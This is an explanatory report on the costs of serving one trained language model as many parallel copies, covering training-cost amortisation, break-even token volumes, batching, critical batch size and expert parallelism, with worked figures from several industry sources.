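# The economics of serving one trained AI model as many parallel copies

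## What is shared when one model serves many users?

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and some current models have a trillion of them. Training finds good values for the weights by adjusting them as the model processes vast amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question, draft a letter or write code.

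Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running copy of it needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The weights stay fixed after training, so a developer can load them onto as many groups of chips as it can afford and serve millions of people. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Because every copy uses the results of the same training, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on educating one person.

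It is less clear whether one model will continue to serve many users. Erdil (2025) noted in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that the cumulative cost of running models had become comparable to the initial cost of training them, and in some cases larger. If running costs dominate, the saving from training only once matters less, and giving different users different models might become worthwhile. That depends on which costs the users of a model share and which costs each user adds.

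### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than a word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able". AI companies often price their services by the token. In this example, the contract and question come to 8,000 tokens and the summary to 1,000, the same proportions as the standard request in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

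The example model here is Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI used for its calculations because it was then the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. Many of those weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. Each token therefore uses only about 32 billion weights, or about 3% of the total.

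The request goes to a group of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at the same time. Two speeds limit how fast each chip can work. The first is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it can do per second, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The second is its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from its memory. Bandwidth matters because the model's weights are stored in that memory, and the chip has to read them before it can calculate with them.

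The chips first process the input, in a stage called prefill. All 8,000 tokens pass through the weights together. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to about 64 billion FLOP per token and more than 500 trillion for the whole contract, not counting the work of relating the tokens to one another. For that work, the model computes two sets of numbers for every token at every layer, a key and a value. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the key as an index of what information is present at that point in the text. The value holds the information itself. The chips store both in the KV cache. Without it, they would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token, which nobody does, according to imec's *What is your GPU*.

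The model then writes the answer, a stage called decode. Each pass through the weights produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The server samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs it through the weights, while the KV cache supplies what the model needs from earlier tokens. This happens a thousand times for a thousand-token summary. Gschwind's *ACM Queue* article *AI* contrasts this with training, where the model processes all the tokens of a text in parallel and so keeps the chips busy. During decode, each token depends on the one before it, so a single user's answer can only be generated one token at a time.

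By Epoch AI's figures, decode takes far longer than prefill. On a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, prefill for the contract takes about one millisecond of calculation. Kimi K2.6's weights fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A thousand steps of decode need a thousand such readings, or 0.87 seconds. These are ideal times, and a lone request would need only some of the experts at each step. On a busy rack, different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips read practically all of the weights at each step, but each reading serves all of those users.

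### Replicas and instances

When people say that a company runs "many copies" of a model, they can mean replicas or instances. A replica is one full set of the weights, loaded on a group of chips and ready to serve requests. An instance is one running conversation, or one agent (a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal), with its own context, meaning the text it has to work from. Hundreds of instances share each replica and the chips it runs on.

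In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, the chief executive of the chip startup MatX, describes the 72-chip rack as a cabinet a few metres tall in which fast switches connect every GPU to every other. He says the links leading out of the rack are about eight times slower. The rack suits a mixture-of-experts model because the operator can put different experts on different chips and send tokens between them over the fast links. Pope's example is a DeepSeek model with 256 experts, which would sit four to a chip on 64 of the 72 chips. The GB200 rack in Epoch AI's calculation has 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip. Kimi K2.6's weights would need more than two chips but fill less than 4% of the rack. The newer version of the rack has 20 terabytes of memory at the same bandwidth, according to the specification in NVIDIA's *GB300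 NVL72*.

That rack could run 870 instances at once, each with its own contract. Epoch AI puts the critical batch size for such requests at roughly this number. Batch size is the number of requests a replica processes in the same step, and beyond the critical value a larger batch no longer lowers the cost per token. Each instance needs about 280 megabytes of KV cache, or 35 kilobytes per token of context. All 870 caches together take up about 244 gigabytes, half the size of the weights. If every instance also needed its own copy of the weights, the weights alone would take up 435 terabytes, and the operator would need 33 racks instead of a small part of one.

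The figure of 870 comes from an idealised calculation, and the fixed delays of real hardware tend to raise the best batch size. The best size also depends on how fast each user wants the answer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* reports tests on GB200 hardware with about 27 to 1,200 simultaneous requests. Each user received 103 tokens per second when there were 167 requests, and 141 tokens per second when there were 27. Epoch AI notes that the largest of these tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the counts do not carry over directly. The tests still confirm that one set of weights serves many conversations at once, and that the operator chooses how many.

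Pope compares a replica to a railway on which a train leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, with whichever requests are ready. A request that has just missed one train waits for the next. Each request on board gets one new token per trip, or about 50 tokens per second, which is within the range of 30 to 60 that Epoch AI saw in spot checks of leading commercial models. The chips need far less than 20 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights. In that time they can read roughly their entire memory, most of which an operator will want to fill with the KV caches of longer or more numerous conversations.

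### What the instances have in common

All instances on a replica share one copy of the weights, and every replica of the model has an identical copy. Sharing is safe because inference only reads the weights. Gschwind describes them as constant throughout the life of a model, whatever the input. Nothing a user types can therefore reach another user's conversation through the weights, and an instance that works out something useful cannot pass it to other instances that way. Any such transfer has to go through text or a new round of training.

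Instances often share their opening instructions too. A company that runs a customer-service assistant typically begins every conversation with the same page of instructions. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these conversations have identical entries in the KV cache up to the first token that differs. The server can compute the shared entries once and reuse them. Baseten's *5.3 Caching* describes a store on the network from which every replica can fetch such entries, although a replica that already has them in its own fast memory will respond sooner.

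From there on everything is private: the context, the part of the KV cache that goes with it, and the random draws that pick each token. The draws alone can give two users different answers to the same question, even if they send it to the same replica at the same time. Their caches then differ from the first differing token onward. The cache is also much more detailed than the text it is computed from. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Llama 3 70B, a smaller model from Meta. To predict the token after the first hundred, it uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

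An instance is not tied to a particular replica. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California. Even a single answer can use two groups of chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 Nvidia H100 chips that runs prefill on one group and decode on another. Only the text of the conversation has to be passed between replicas, because any replica can rebuild the KV cache from it by running prefill again, though this takes extra compute.

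Philosophers draw the same distinction when they ask what, if anything, in such a system could count as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin separate the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to virtual entities bound to threads of conversation, rather than to the hardware or the abstract model. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, starts from the fact that a cluster of GPUs often interweaves the computations for many replies, and finds it unclear how many minds to count there, if any. Cost accounting depends only on the fact that the hardware and the conversations do not match up one to one, and not on how many minds there are.

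Sources use different terms for what this report calls a replica. Baseten also uses "replica", but Erdil uses "instance". His "instance size" is a number of GPUs, and when too many requests arrive he recommends spreading them "across multiple instances". Epoch AI uses the word the same way when it allots a few dozen GPUs to each instance. A reader who mistook these instances for conversations would conclude that every chat occupies dozens of chips, and would overstate the hardware bill by a factor of several hundred.

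### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A fixed cost is paid once, no matter how much use follows. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of use, and average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units.

Consider a cookery school. It pays $6,000 to have a course written. Each lesson costs $200 for the room and the teacher, whether one pupil comes or twenty, and each pupil uses $10 of ingredients. Write F for the cost of the course, N for all the pupils who ever take it, S for the cost of a lesson, B for the number of pupils in the room and m for the ingredients. If each pupil comes to one lesson, then

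average cost per pupil = F/N + S/B + m

With 2,000 pupils in classes of twenty, the school spends $23 per pupil, made up of $3 towards the course, $10 towards the lesson and $10 for the pupil's individual costs. Teaching the same 2,000 pupils one at a time would cost $213 each, even though the cost of the course is spread just as widely. If the school taught only one full class of twenty, the cost would be $320 each, because only those twenty would share the cost of the course. The marginal cost of one more pupil is $10 if a class has a free place and $210 if the school has to put on another lesson.

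All instances of a model share its training. Instances running on the same replica also share the reading of the weights, which the chips do once per step for the whole batch. Each instance adds its own calculations and the reading of its own KV cache.

Serving one trained model to many users therefore saves money in two separate ways. The developer trains the model once and can spread F over every token it produces before it is retired, wherever it runs. Requests on the same replica in the same few milliseconds also share S, so this second saving depends on how many users are present at once. Either saving can exist without the other. A company that downloads Kimi K2.6 and rents it out by the token has paid nothing for its training but still gains from full batches. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone at home benefits from another firm's spending on training but bears the full cost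 of each reading of the weights.

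## How large is the training cost, and how is it spread?

Let F be everything a developer spends before a model can answer its first request, and Q the number of tokens the model serves before the developer retires it. Let c be the marginal cost of a token, including its share of each reading of the weights. Then

average cost per token = F/Q + c

Round figures on the scale of 2026 show how much depends on Q. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development (R&D) in the four months before it released GPT-5, so this example sets F at $5 billion. Developers don't publish c, so the example assumes it is $2 per million tokens at every level of use. It also assumes that the model stays in service for four months. The second column below converts the tokens into requests the size of the contract summary,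 with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

| Tokens served in four months | Requests per day | F/Q per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 90 million | $50 | $52 |
| 1 quadrillion | 900 million | $5 | $7 |
| 10 quadrillion | 9 billion | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, provides a price to compare with these costs. It is priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The contract summary would cost the user about 10 cents, or $11.56 per million tokens, before any discount for cached input. At $11.56 per million tokens, a developer with the lightest workload in the table would recover less than a quarter of its costs. To break even, it would have to serve F/(p − c) tokens, where p is the price,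 or about 520 trillion tokens in this case.

The first tenfold increase in use lowers the average cost by $45 per million tokens, and the second lowers it by only $4.50. At 10 quadrillion tokens, F makes up a fifth of the average cost. A developer that spent another $5 billion to serve the same customers would add 50 cents per million tokens.

### What goes into F

The easiest part of F to estimate from outside is the final training run, which produces the weights that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn a run's FLOP into dollars like this:

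cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 989 trillion FLOP per second. They assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most kinds of training, and they price a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

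Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to remarks by its chief science officer in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. Denain and Wu's ranges put the cost between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, costs more per FLOP because the model writes out its attempts, and this decoding uses less of the chips' capacity. If half of the 10²⁶ FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would cost about $440 million.

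These sums agree with the record of known training runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023, which means the cost about doubled each year. Costs had risen faster before that. Fortune (2024) gives an outside estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, released in 2020, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025, but no run with a public cost estimate has come near that.

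The final training run is a small part of the cost of development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took 9.6% of this. They also estimated the share for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the accounts that both had to publish when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest of the money went on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data (training text written by other models), and on models that the companies never released.

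The evidence on leading developers is limited, because OpenAI is the only one among the three companies and its figure dates from 2024. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. Still, final runs would have to cost more than twice Denain and Wu's estimates to make up most of the R&D computing at any of the three companies.

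Failed experiments belong in F as much as successful ones do, because the developer could not know beforehand which would fail. Developers also now have enough computing capacity to run experiments as large as the training runs that once produced flagship models. Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

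Developers pay for staff and data in addition to computing. According to figures that Epoch AI compiled from the two Chinese companies' accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D computing in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million respectively in the first half of the year. Staff cost between a third and two fifths as much as R&D computing, although the staff figures include salespeople and managers as well as researchers. The accounts do not list data separately. The computing figures already include the cost of generating synthetic data, and other data costs are payments to the people who write, license or check data.

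These figures allow a rough check on the $5 billion. If a $250 million final run is 9.6% to 22.6% of the cost of R&D computing, that computing costs $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion in total. Adding staff costs in the same proportion as at the Chinese companies gives an F of about $1.5 billion to $3.6 billion. The $5 billion is higher, as expected, since it covers everything OpenAI was researching at the time, including work for later models.

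### Earning it back in months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, whereas a factory owner can spread the cost of a building over decades. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion over those months and spent $4 billion on inference, which left a gross profit of $2 billion against the $5 billion of R&D. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the R&D cost, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

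The comparison is rough because Sevilla and colleagues had only company-wide figures. The $6 billion therefore includes revenue from older models such as GPT-4o, which customers kept using after GPT-5 was released. This also means a model can keep bringing in revenue for a while after a better one comes out.

Some models have led for even less time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2, priced 20% lower, in early November. If the model in the worked example had two months instead of four, it would have to serve almost 9 trillion tokens a day to break even, rather than 4.4 trillion.

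Falling prices make the training cost harder to recover. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. If competition forced the price in the example down at the same rate, from $11.56 per million tokens, while the marginal cost c stayed at $2, the price would fall below marginal cost after a little over eight months. To recover its $5 billion by then, a developer that served the same number of tokens every month would need to serve about 1,450 trillion in total, nearly three times as many as at a constant price.

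This is probably too pessimistic. A developer can lower its own c with better software, and customers who have built their systems around one model may not switch as soon as a cheaper one matches its test scores. Larger sales help too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 40% gross margin Anthropic had projected for 2025, a developer with that revenue could recover $5 billion in a little over two months. But F grows along with the business. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, for training and inference together.

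### Training a model and educating a person

Developers put billions of dollars into a model that stays ahead for only a few months because so many instances use the same training at the same time.

Suppose extra education would raise a worker's output by $5,000 a year. Over a forty-year career, that is worth at most $200,000, and a school has to teach each worker who is to benefit. Now suppose extra training would raise the output of each instance of a model by the same amount, and that a million instances are running at any time. If the model is in use for four months, the gain is about $1.7 billion, and the developer pays for the training once. The model's short life matters much less than the copying, because a million instances working for four months put in as much time as more than 8,000 people do in forty-year careers.

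The advantage disappears if there is little work for the model to do. With 120 instances, the extra training would be worth $200,000, the same as the worker's education, and with fewer it would be worth less. The case for spending more on a model than on a person therefore depends on demand, as does the low average cost in the table.

People share some of the one-time work that learning depends on. An author writes a textbook once for any number of students, and everyone can use a discovery freely after someone has made it. But each student still has to spend years learning what is in the textbook, however good it is. Epoch AI distinguishes innovation, which benefits both humans and AI systems, from replication, which only AI systems can exploit.

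### What the next model can reuse

Part of the training cost, F, pays for things a developer can reuse for a second model. That model can learn from the same collection of text, and engineers can train it with the same code. They also know by then which methods work at scale, which may be the most valuable result of the earlier experiments.

Sometimes the second model can start from the first one's weights. Developers usually produce a base with a long stage of general training, then adapt it with shorter training for conversation, coding or other work. Denain and Wu think that if OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai made private models for particular customers, they probably did so with a small amount of additional training on the bases of their public ones. Two products can also share one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the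 same model with different levels of safeguards, so nearly all of F went towards both. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, and Mythos to approved users whose work in cybersecurity or the life sciences requires looser limits.

A new base model needs its own final training run. If the developer changes the model's size or design, the old weights are mostly useless as a starting point, and any adaptation built on them has to be done again. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had a new base, despite its name, because its knowledge extended to a later date and OpenAI had apparently built it on a new architecture. Some data and experiments also become less useful, because the world changes after the developer collects its text and a method that worked in a small model may fail in a much larger one.

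Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a second set of models of the same size would have needed about $500 million of computing instead of $5 billion if everything except the final training runs had carried over from the first set. The real cost would be higher because researchers would still want to run new experiments.

Reuse also affects whether a model has paid for itself. Amodei proposes treating each model as a separate business, and *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* gives his example of one that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million the next year. A model's profit then depends on how much of the shared research one charges to it. GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion, for example, covers its costs only if no more than 40% of the $5 billion was for GPT-5 alone. No accounting rule determines that share, because the same experiments may have helped to produce several models.

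Rivals can also benefit from some of F without paying for it, by reading the developer's publications and by training their own models on its model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company that can skip the experiments should spend a larger share of its R&D computing on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that pattern, though Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. To the extent that copying works, competitors can match a model sooner and charge less, so its developer has less time to recover F.

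## Why is it cheaper to answer many requests together?

A developer needs months of sales to recover the training cost F, but sharing each reading of the weights among many requests saves money within milliseconds. This second saving largely determines the marginal cost c, which was $2 per million tokens in the break-even example.

A chip has too little fast memory near its arithmetic units to keep the weights there from one token to the next. Nvidia's H100 has about 50 megabytes of this memory, while one layer of Meta's Llama 2 70B takes up 1.75 gigabytes, by Erdil's figures. The chip therefore reads the weights again at every step. When a hundred conversations share a step, the chip still reads the weights only once, although it does a hundred times as much arithmetic.

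### The critical batch size

Erdil begins with the simplest case: short conversations on a single chip, with a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its weights for every token. His notation reuses some letters from the earlier formulas with new meanings:

- N is the number of weights in the model.
- p is the number of bytes that each weight takes up.
- B is the chip's memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
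- C is the chip's arithmetic speed, in FLOP per second.
- b is the batch size.

Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds. At two FLOP per weight for each token, the arithmetic for the whole batch takes 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can read the next weights while it calculates with the previous ones, which means that the slower of the two tasks sets the pace:

time per step = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Each step produces b tokens, one for every conversation. Dividing by b gives the chip time that each token uses, and the rent for that time is the token's cost:

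chip time per token = max(pN/(bB), 2N/C)

Suppose an H100 runs a dense model with 30 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes). Erdil puts the chip's speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and its memory bandwidth at 3.3 terabytes per second. Reading the 60 gigabytes of weights takes 18 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $10. If 300 users share each step, the step still takes 18 milliseconds, and a million tokens cost a little over 3 cents.

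The saving stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting pN/B equal to 2Nb/C and solving for b gives the critical batch size:

b* = pC/2B

For the H100 at 16 bits, this is 2 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or about 300. N cancels out, so a dense model of 8 billion weights and one of 400 billion have the same critical batch size. Storing the weights at 8 bits doesn't change it either, because p halves and the chip's arithmetic speed doubles. Pope says in his Dwarkesh Podcast lecture the ratio has stayed fairly stable from Nvidia's A100 to its B100, since each generation improved both arithmetic and bandwidth.

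Below b*, adding a user lowers the cost per token for everyone and slows nobody down. Above b*, the chip has no spare computing capacity, so the step time grows in proportion to the number of users and the cost per token stops falling.

### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip GB200 rack includes the input and the KV caches, which the simple formula leaves out. Each request is the size of the contract summary, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds in total, almost all of it during the thousand decode steps. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading its own cache. It also needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, 1 for the input and 0.5 for the output.

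The rack can overlap these tasks through chunked prefill. While decode keeps the memory busy, the idle arithmetic units process the input of new requests in pieces. For a batch of b requests, the total time in milliseconds is then the larger of 869 + 0.5b and 1.5b. The two are equal at about 870 requests.

The table shows this calculation for several batch sizes, using Pope's round figure of $2 per chip-hour, or $144 an hour for the rack. A different rent would change all the costs in proportion.

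| Requests at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 | $34.78 |
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,400 | 1,140 | $3.50 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 | $0.37 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 | $0.06 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 383 | $0.06 |

Answering 870 requests at once instead of one raises the rack's output 580-fold and reduces each user's speed by a third. Doubling the number of requests again, to 1,740, saves no more money because each user's speed halves and total output stays the same.

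The marginal cost of a request is far below the average cost until the batch reaches 870 requests. In a batch of 100, each request uses 9.2 milliseconds of rack time on average, but one more would add only half a millisecond. Beyond 870, each additional request adds 1.5 milliseconds, which is also the average.

### How large the saving is in practice

These are ideal times, so Epoch AI estimated the losses by comparing its calculation with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. A more detailed version of the calculation puts the rack's ideal output at 640,000 tokens per second, and these losses reduce it to 400,000.

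The figure for the lone request also needs correcting, because Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. A lone request would therefore read 16 gigabytes per step instead of 500. On ideal hardware it would finish a thousand steps in about 29 milliseconds, and the saving from batching would shrink to about 20-fold. No real system comes close to that speed, because fixed delays alone would take five seconds over those thousand steps. These delays limit a lone user to about 200 tokens per second, so the saving on a whole rack is about 2,000-fold.

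But an operator with one user would not set aside 72 chips. Three chips have enough memory for the weights, and with Epoch AI's fitted losses they would produce about 140 tokens per second, or 46 per chip. The busy rack produces 5,600 per chip, about 120 times as many. Part of that difference comes from speculative decoding, which the figure of 400,000 tokens per second for the rack assumes. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so several tokens of the same conversation share a reading of the weights. If this made the lone user's answer three times as fast, the saving from serving many users together would be about 40-fold. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI did not fit its losses to a three-chip system with one user, but it is a fairer comparison than 580-fold.

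Measurements on smaller systems suggest a similar saving. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran three open models on H100s at 1 to 200 requests per second, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request. Mixtral 8x7B, on two chips, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. Across the six combinations of model and precision, the cost fell by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3 from the lowest rate to saturation. On the older A100, it fell by a factor of 7 to 11.4.

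Light traffic can be hard to notice with the usual monitoring tools. Patil points out that a chip serving a single user may register as almost fully busy, because it is always running something. Most of the public cost calculators Patil surveyed take only a model and a number of tokens as inputs, so a company that plans to run its own model for a few hundred staff could underestimate its costs many times over by relying on one.

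### Why estimates of the best batch size differ

Pope arrives at a critical batch size of 2,000 to 3,000, well above both 300 and 870, and says that serving users one at a time can be a thousand times worse. His larger batch follows from the mixture-of-experts design. A large batch needs practically all the weights at each step, but each token does arithmetic with only a few of them. It therefore takes more tokens to occupy the arithmetic units for as long as the reading lasts:

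b* = (pC/2B) × (total weights / weights used per token)

For a DeepSeek model, Pope takes the second factor as 8 because each token uses 32 of 256 experts. Multiplying this by 300 gives 2,400. The thousand-fold saving, like Epoch AI's 580, is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it includes the cost of reading every expert in the cost of serving a lone user.

The factor of 8 is too low for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reports that each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, plus some weights outside those experts, such as the ones for attention, which relates tokens to one another. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, a factor of 18, which puts b* at about 5,400. Pope adds that operators often double or triple the calculated figure, because real hardware is less efficient than the formula assumes. Doubling or tripling 2,400 gives 4,800 to 7,200, a range that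 includes 5,400, so the practical advice is still about right.

The formula gives an even larger figure for Kimi K2.6, whose factor is 31. The next table starts from a dense model on Epoch AI's rack and adds one consideration at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Critical batch size |
|---|---|
| A dense model, output only | 310 |
| Only 32 billion of the trillion weights used per token | 9,800 |
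| Also passing 8,000 input tokens through the weights | 1,090 |
| Also the arithmetic of attention | 580 |
| Also reading each conversation's KV cache | 870 |

The input makes the largest difference. All 8,000 of its tokens can share one reading of the weights, so processing it takes a lot of arithmetic but hardly any bandwidth. On a rack that handles both stages, this uses up most of the spare arithmetic capacity that could have served more conversations. The 870 therefore applies to chips that both process input and write output, with requests of this shape. Pope's formula and Erdil's 300, which is for a dense model, apply to chips that only write output. At one point Epoch AI puts the arithmetic for writing output at 0.3 milliseconds per request instead of 0.5, which would raise the 870 to about 1,090.

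Chips read nearly all the experts only when the batch is large enough. If each token were routed at random to one in every s experts, the share of experts needed by a batch of b tokens would be 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ, according to Erdil's formula. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32, so one token needs 3% of the experts in a layer, 64 tokens need about 87%, and 100 tokens need 96%. Beyond that, adding users barely increases the number of experts the chips must read.

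*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) provides a check on the effect of sparsity. It analyses a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, whose ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is about an eighth of the H100's. A dense model on these chips would have a critical batch size of just under 40, so with 64 conversations of 8,192 tokens, arithmetic should already be the limit. In the analysis, memory still limits the sparse model, and reading weights takes 14.7 of the 15.3 milliseconds of memory time per step. That agrees with the formula, in which sparsity raises the critical batch size on these chips by a factor of 18, to about 680.

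A provider that sells fast answers does better with fewer users per step than the critical batch size, because chips also have to exchange data and this traffic grows with the batch. In Erdil's fuller model, which assumes that customers will pay a lot more for speed, the best batch sizes for five well-known AI models range from 58 to 247.

### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at random times, and their answers differ in length. In the older method, static batching, the server collects several requests, runs them together and starts the next group only when the longest answer is complete. Lockwood's *continuous batching* gives an example with three requests that need four, two and one output tokens. The server runs four decode steps with three places each, but only seven of the twelve places produce a useful token. The two short requests also wait at the start while the server processes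 the longest input.

Continuous batching forms a new batch at every step. When one answer ends, a waiting request can take its place at the next step, a few milliseconds later. This lets each step start on schedule with whichever requests are ready, like the trains in Pope's comparison. Lockwood dates the method to 2022, and Patil credits a system called Orca with laying its foundations. It is now standard, and SemiAnalysis notes in *Continuous batching* that every serving program in its benchmarks uses it.

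Continuous batching fills empty places in a batch only if requests are waiting. When demand is low, such as when most customers are asleep, the provider has to run small batches, serve from fewer replicas or find other work for the chips.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

A sparse model needs thousands of conversations per step, and their KV caches would not fit on a handful of chips. Expert parallelism solves this by placing different experts on different chips, so one large batch can share a single set of experts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described such a system in an early 2025 post, translated in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

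DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, in nodes of eight with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip. The weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than a node can hold, so a replica would need at least two nodes. For decode, DeepSeek used 18 nodes, or 144 chips. Each chip kept its own copy of the attention weights and processed its own conversations. It held only two of the routed experts in each layer, whereas a chip in a two-node replica would hold 16.

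Each DeepSeek node generated about 14,800 tokens per second during decode, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, and each user received 20 to 22 per second. That implies about 700 conversations per node, or 88 per chip, and 12,700 across the 144 chips. At 88 conversations per chip, each expert in a two-node replica would process about 44 tokens per step. In the 18-node system, each expert processes about 400, and each chip reads an eighth as many expert weights as it would in the two-node replica.

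The drawback of this arrangement is that, at every layer, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to travel back. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the H800 made this harder, because Nvidia had cut the speed of the links within a node from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. DeepSeek split each batch in two, so that the chips could process one half while the other half's data was in transit. Each half then has about 6,300 conversations, a little above the formula's target of 5,400.

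Uneven demand is another difficulty, because a chip with popular experts delays all the others. DeepSeek kept 32 extra copies of experts to even out the load. Erdil explains that adding chips doesn't increase communication much, because each token still goes to only eight experts. It may have to cross slower links to reach them, though, unless all the chips are in one 72-chip rack.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares such a rack, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, with H200 chips. When each user receives 59 tokens per second, R1 costs $0.18 per million tokens on the rack and $0.81 on the H200s. At 98 tokens per second, it costs $0.28 and $2.23. The GB300 is also a newer chip, so the wider links explain only part of the difference.

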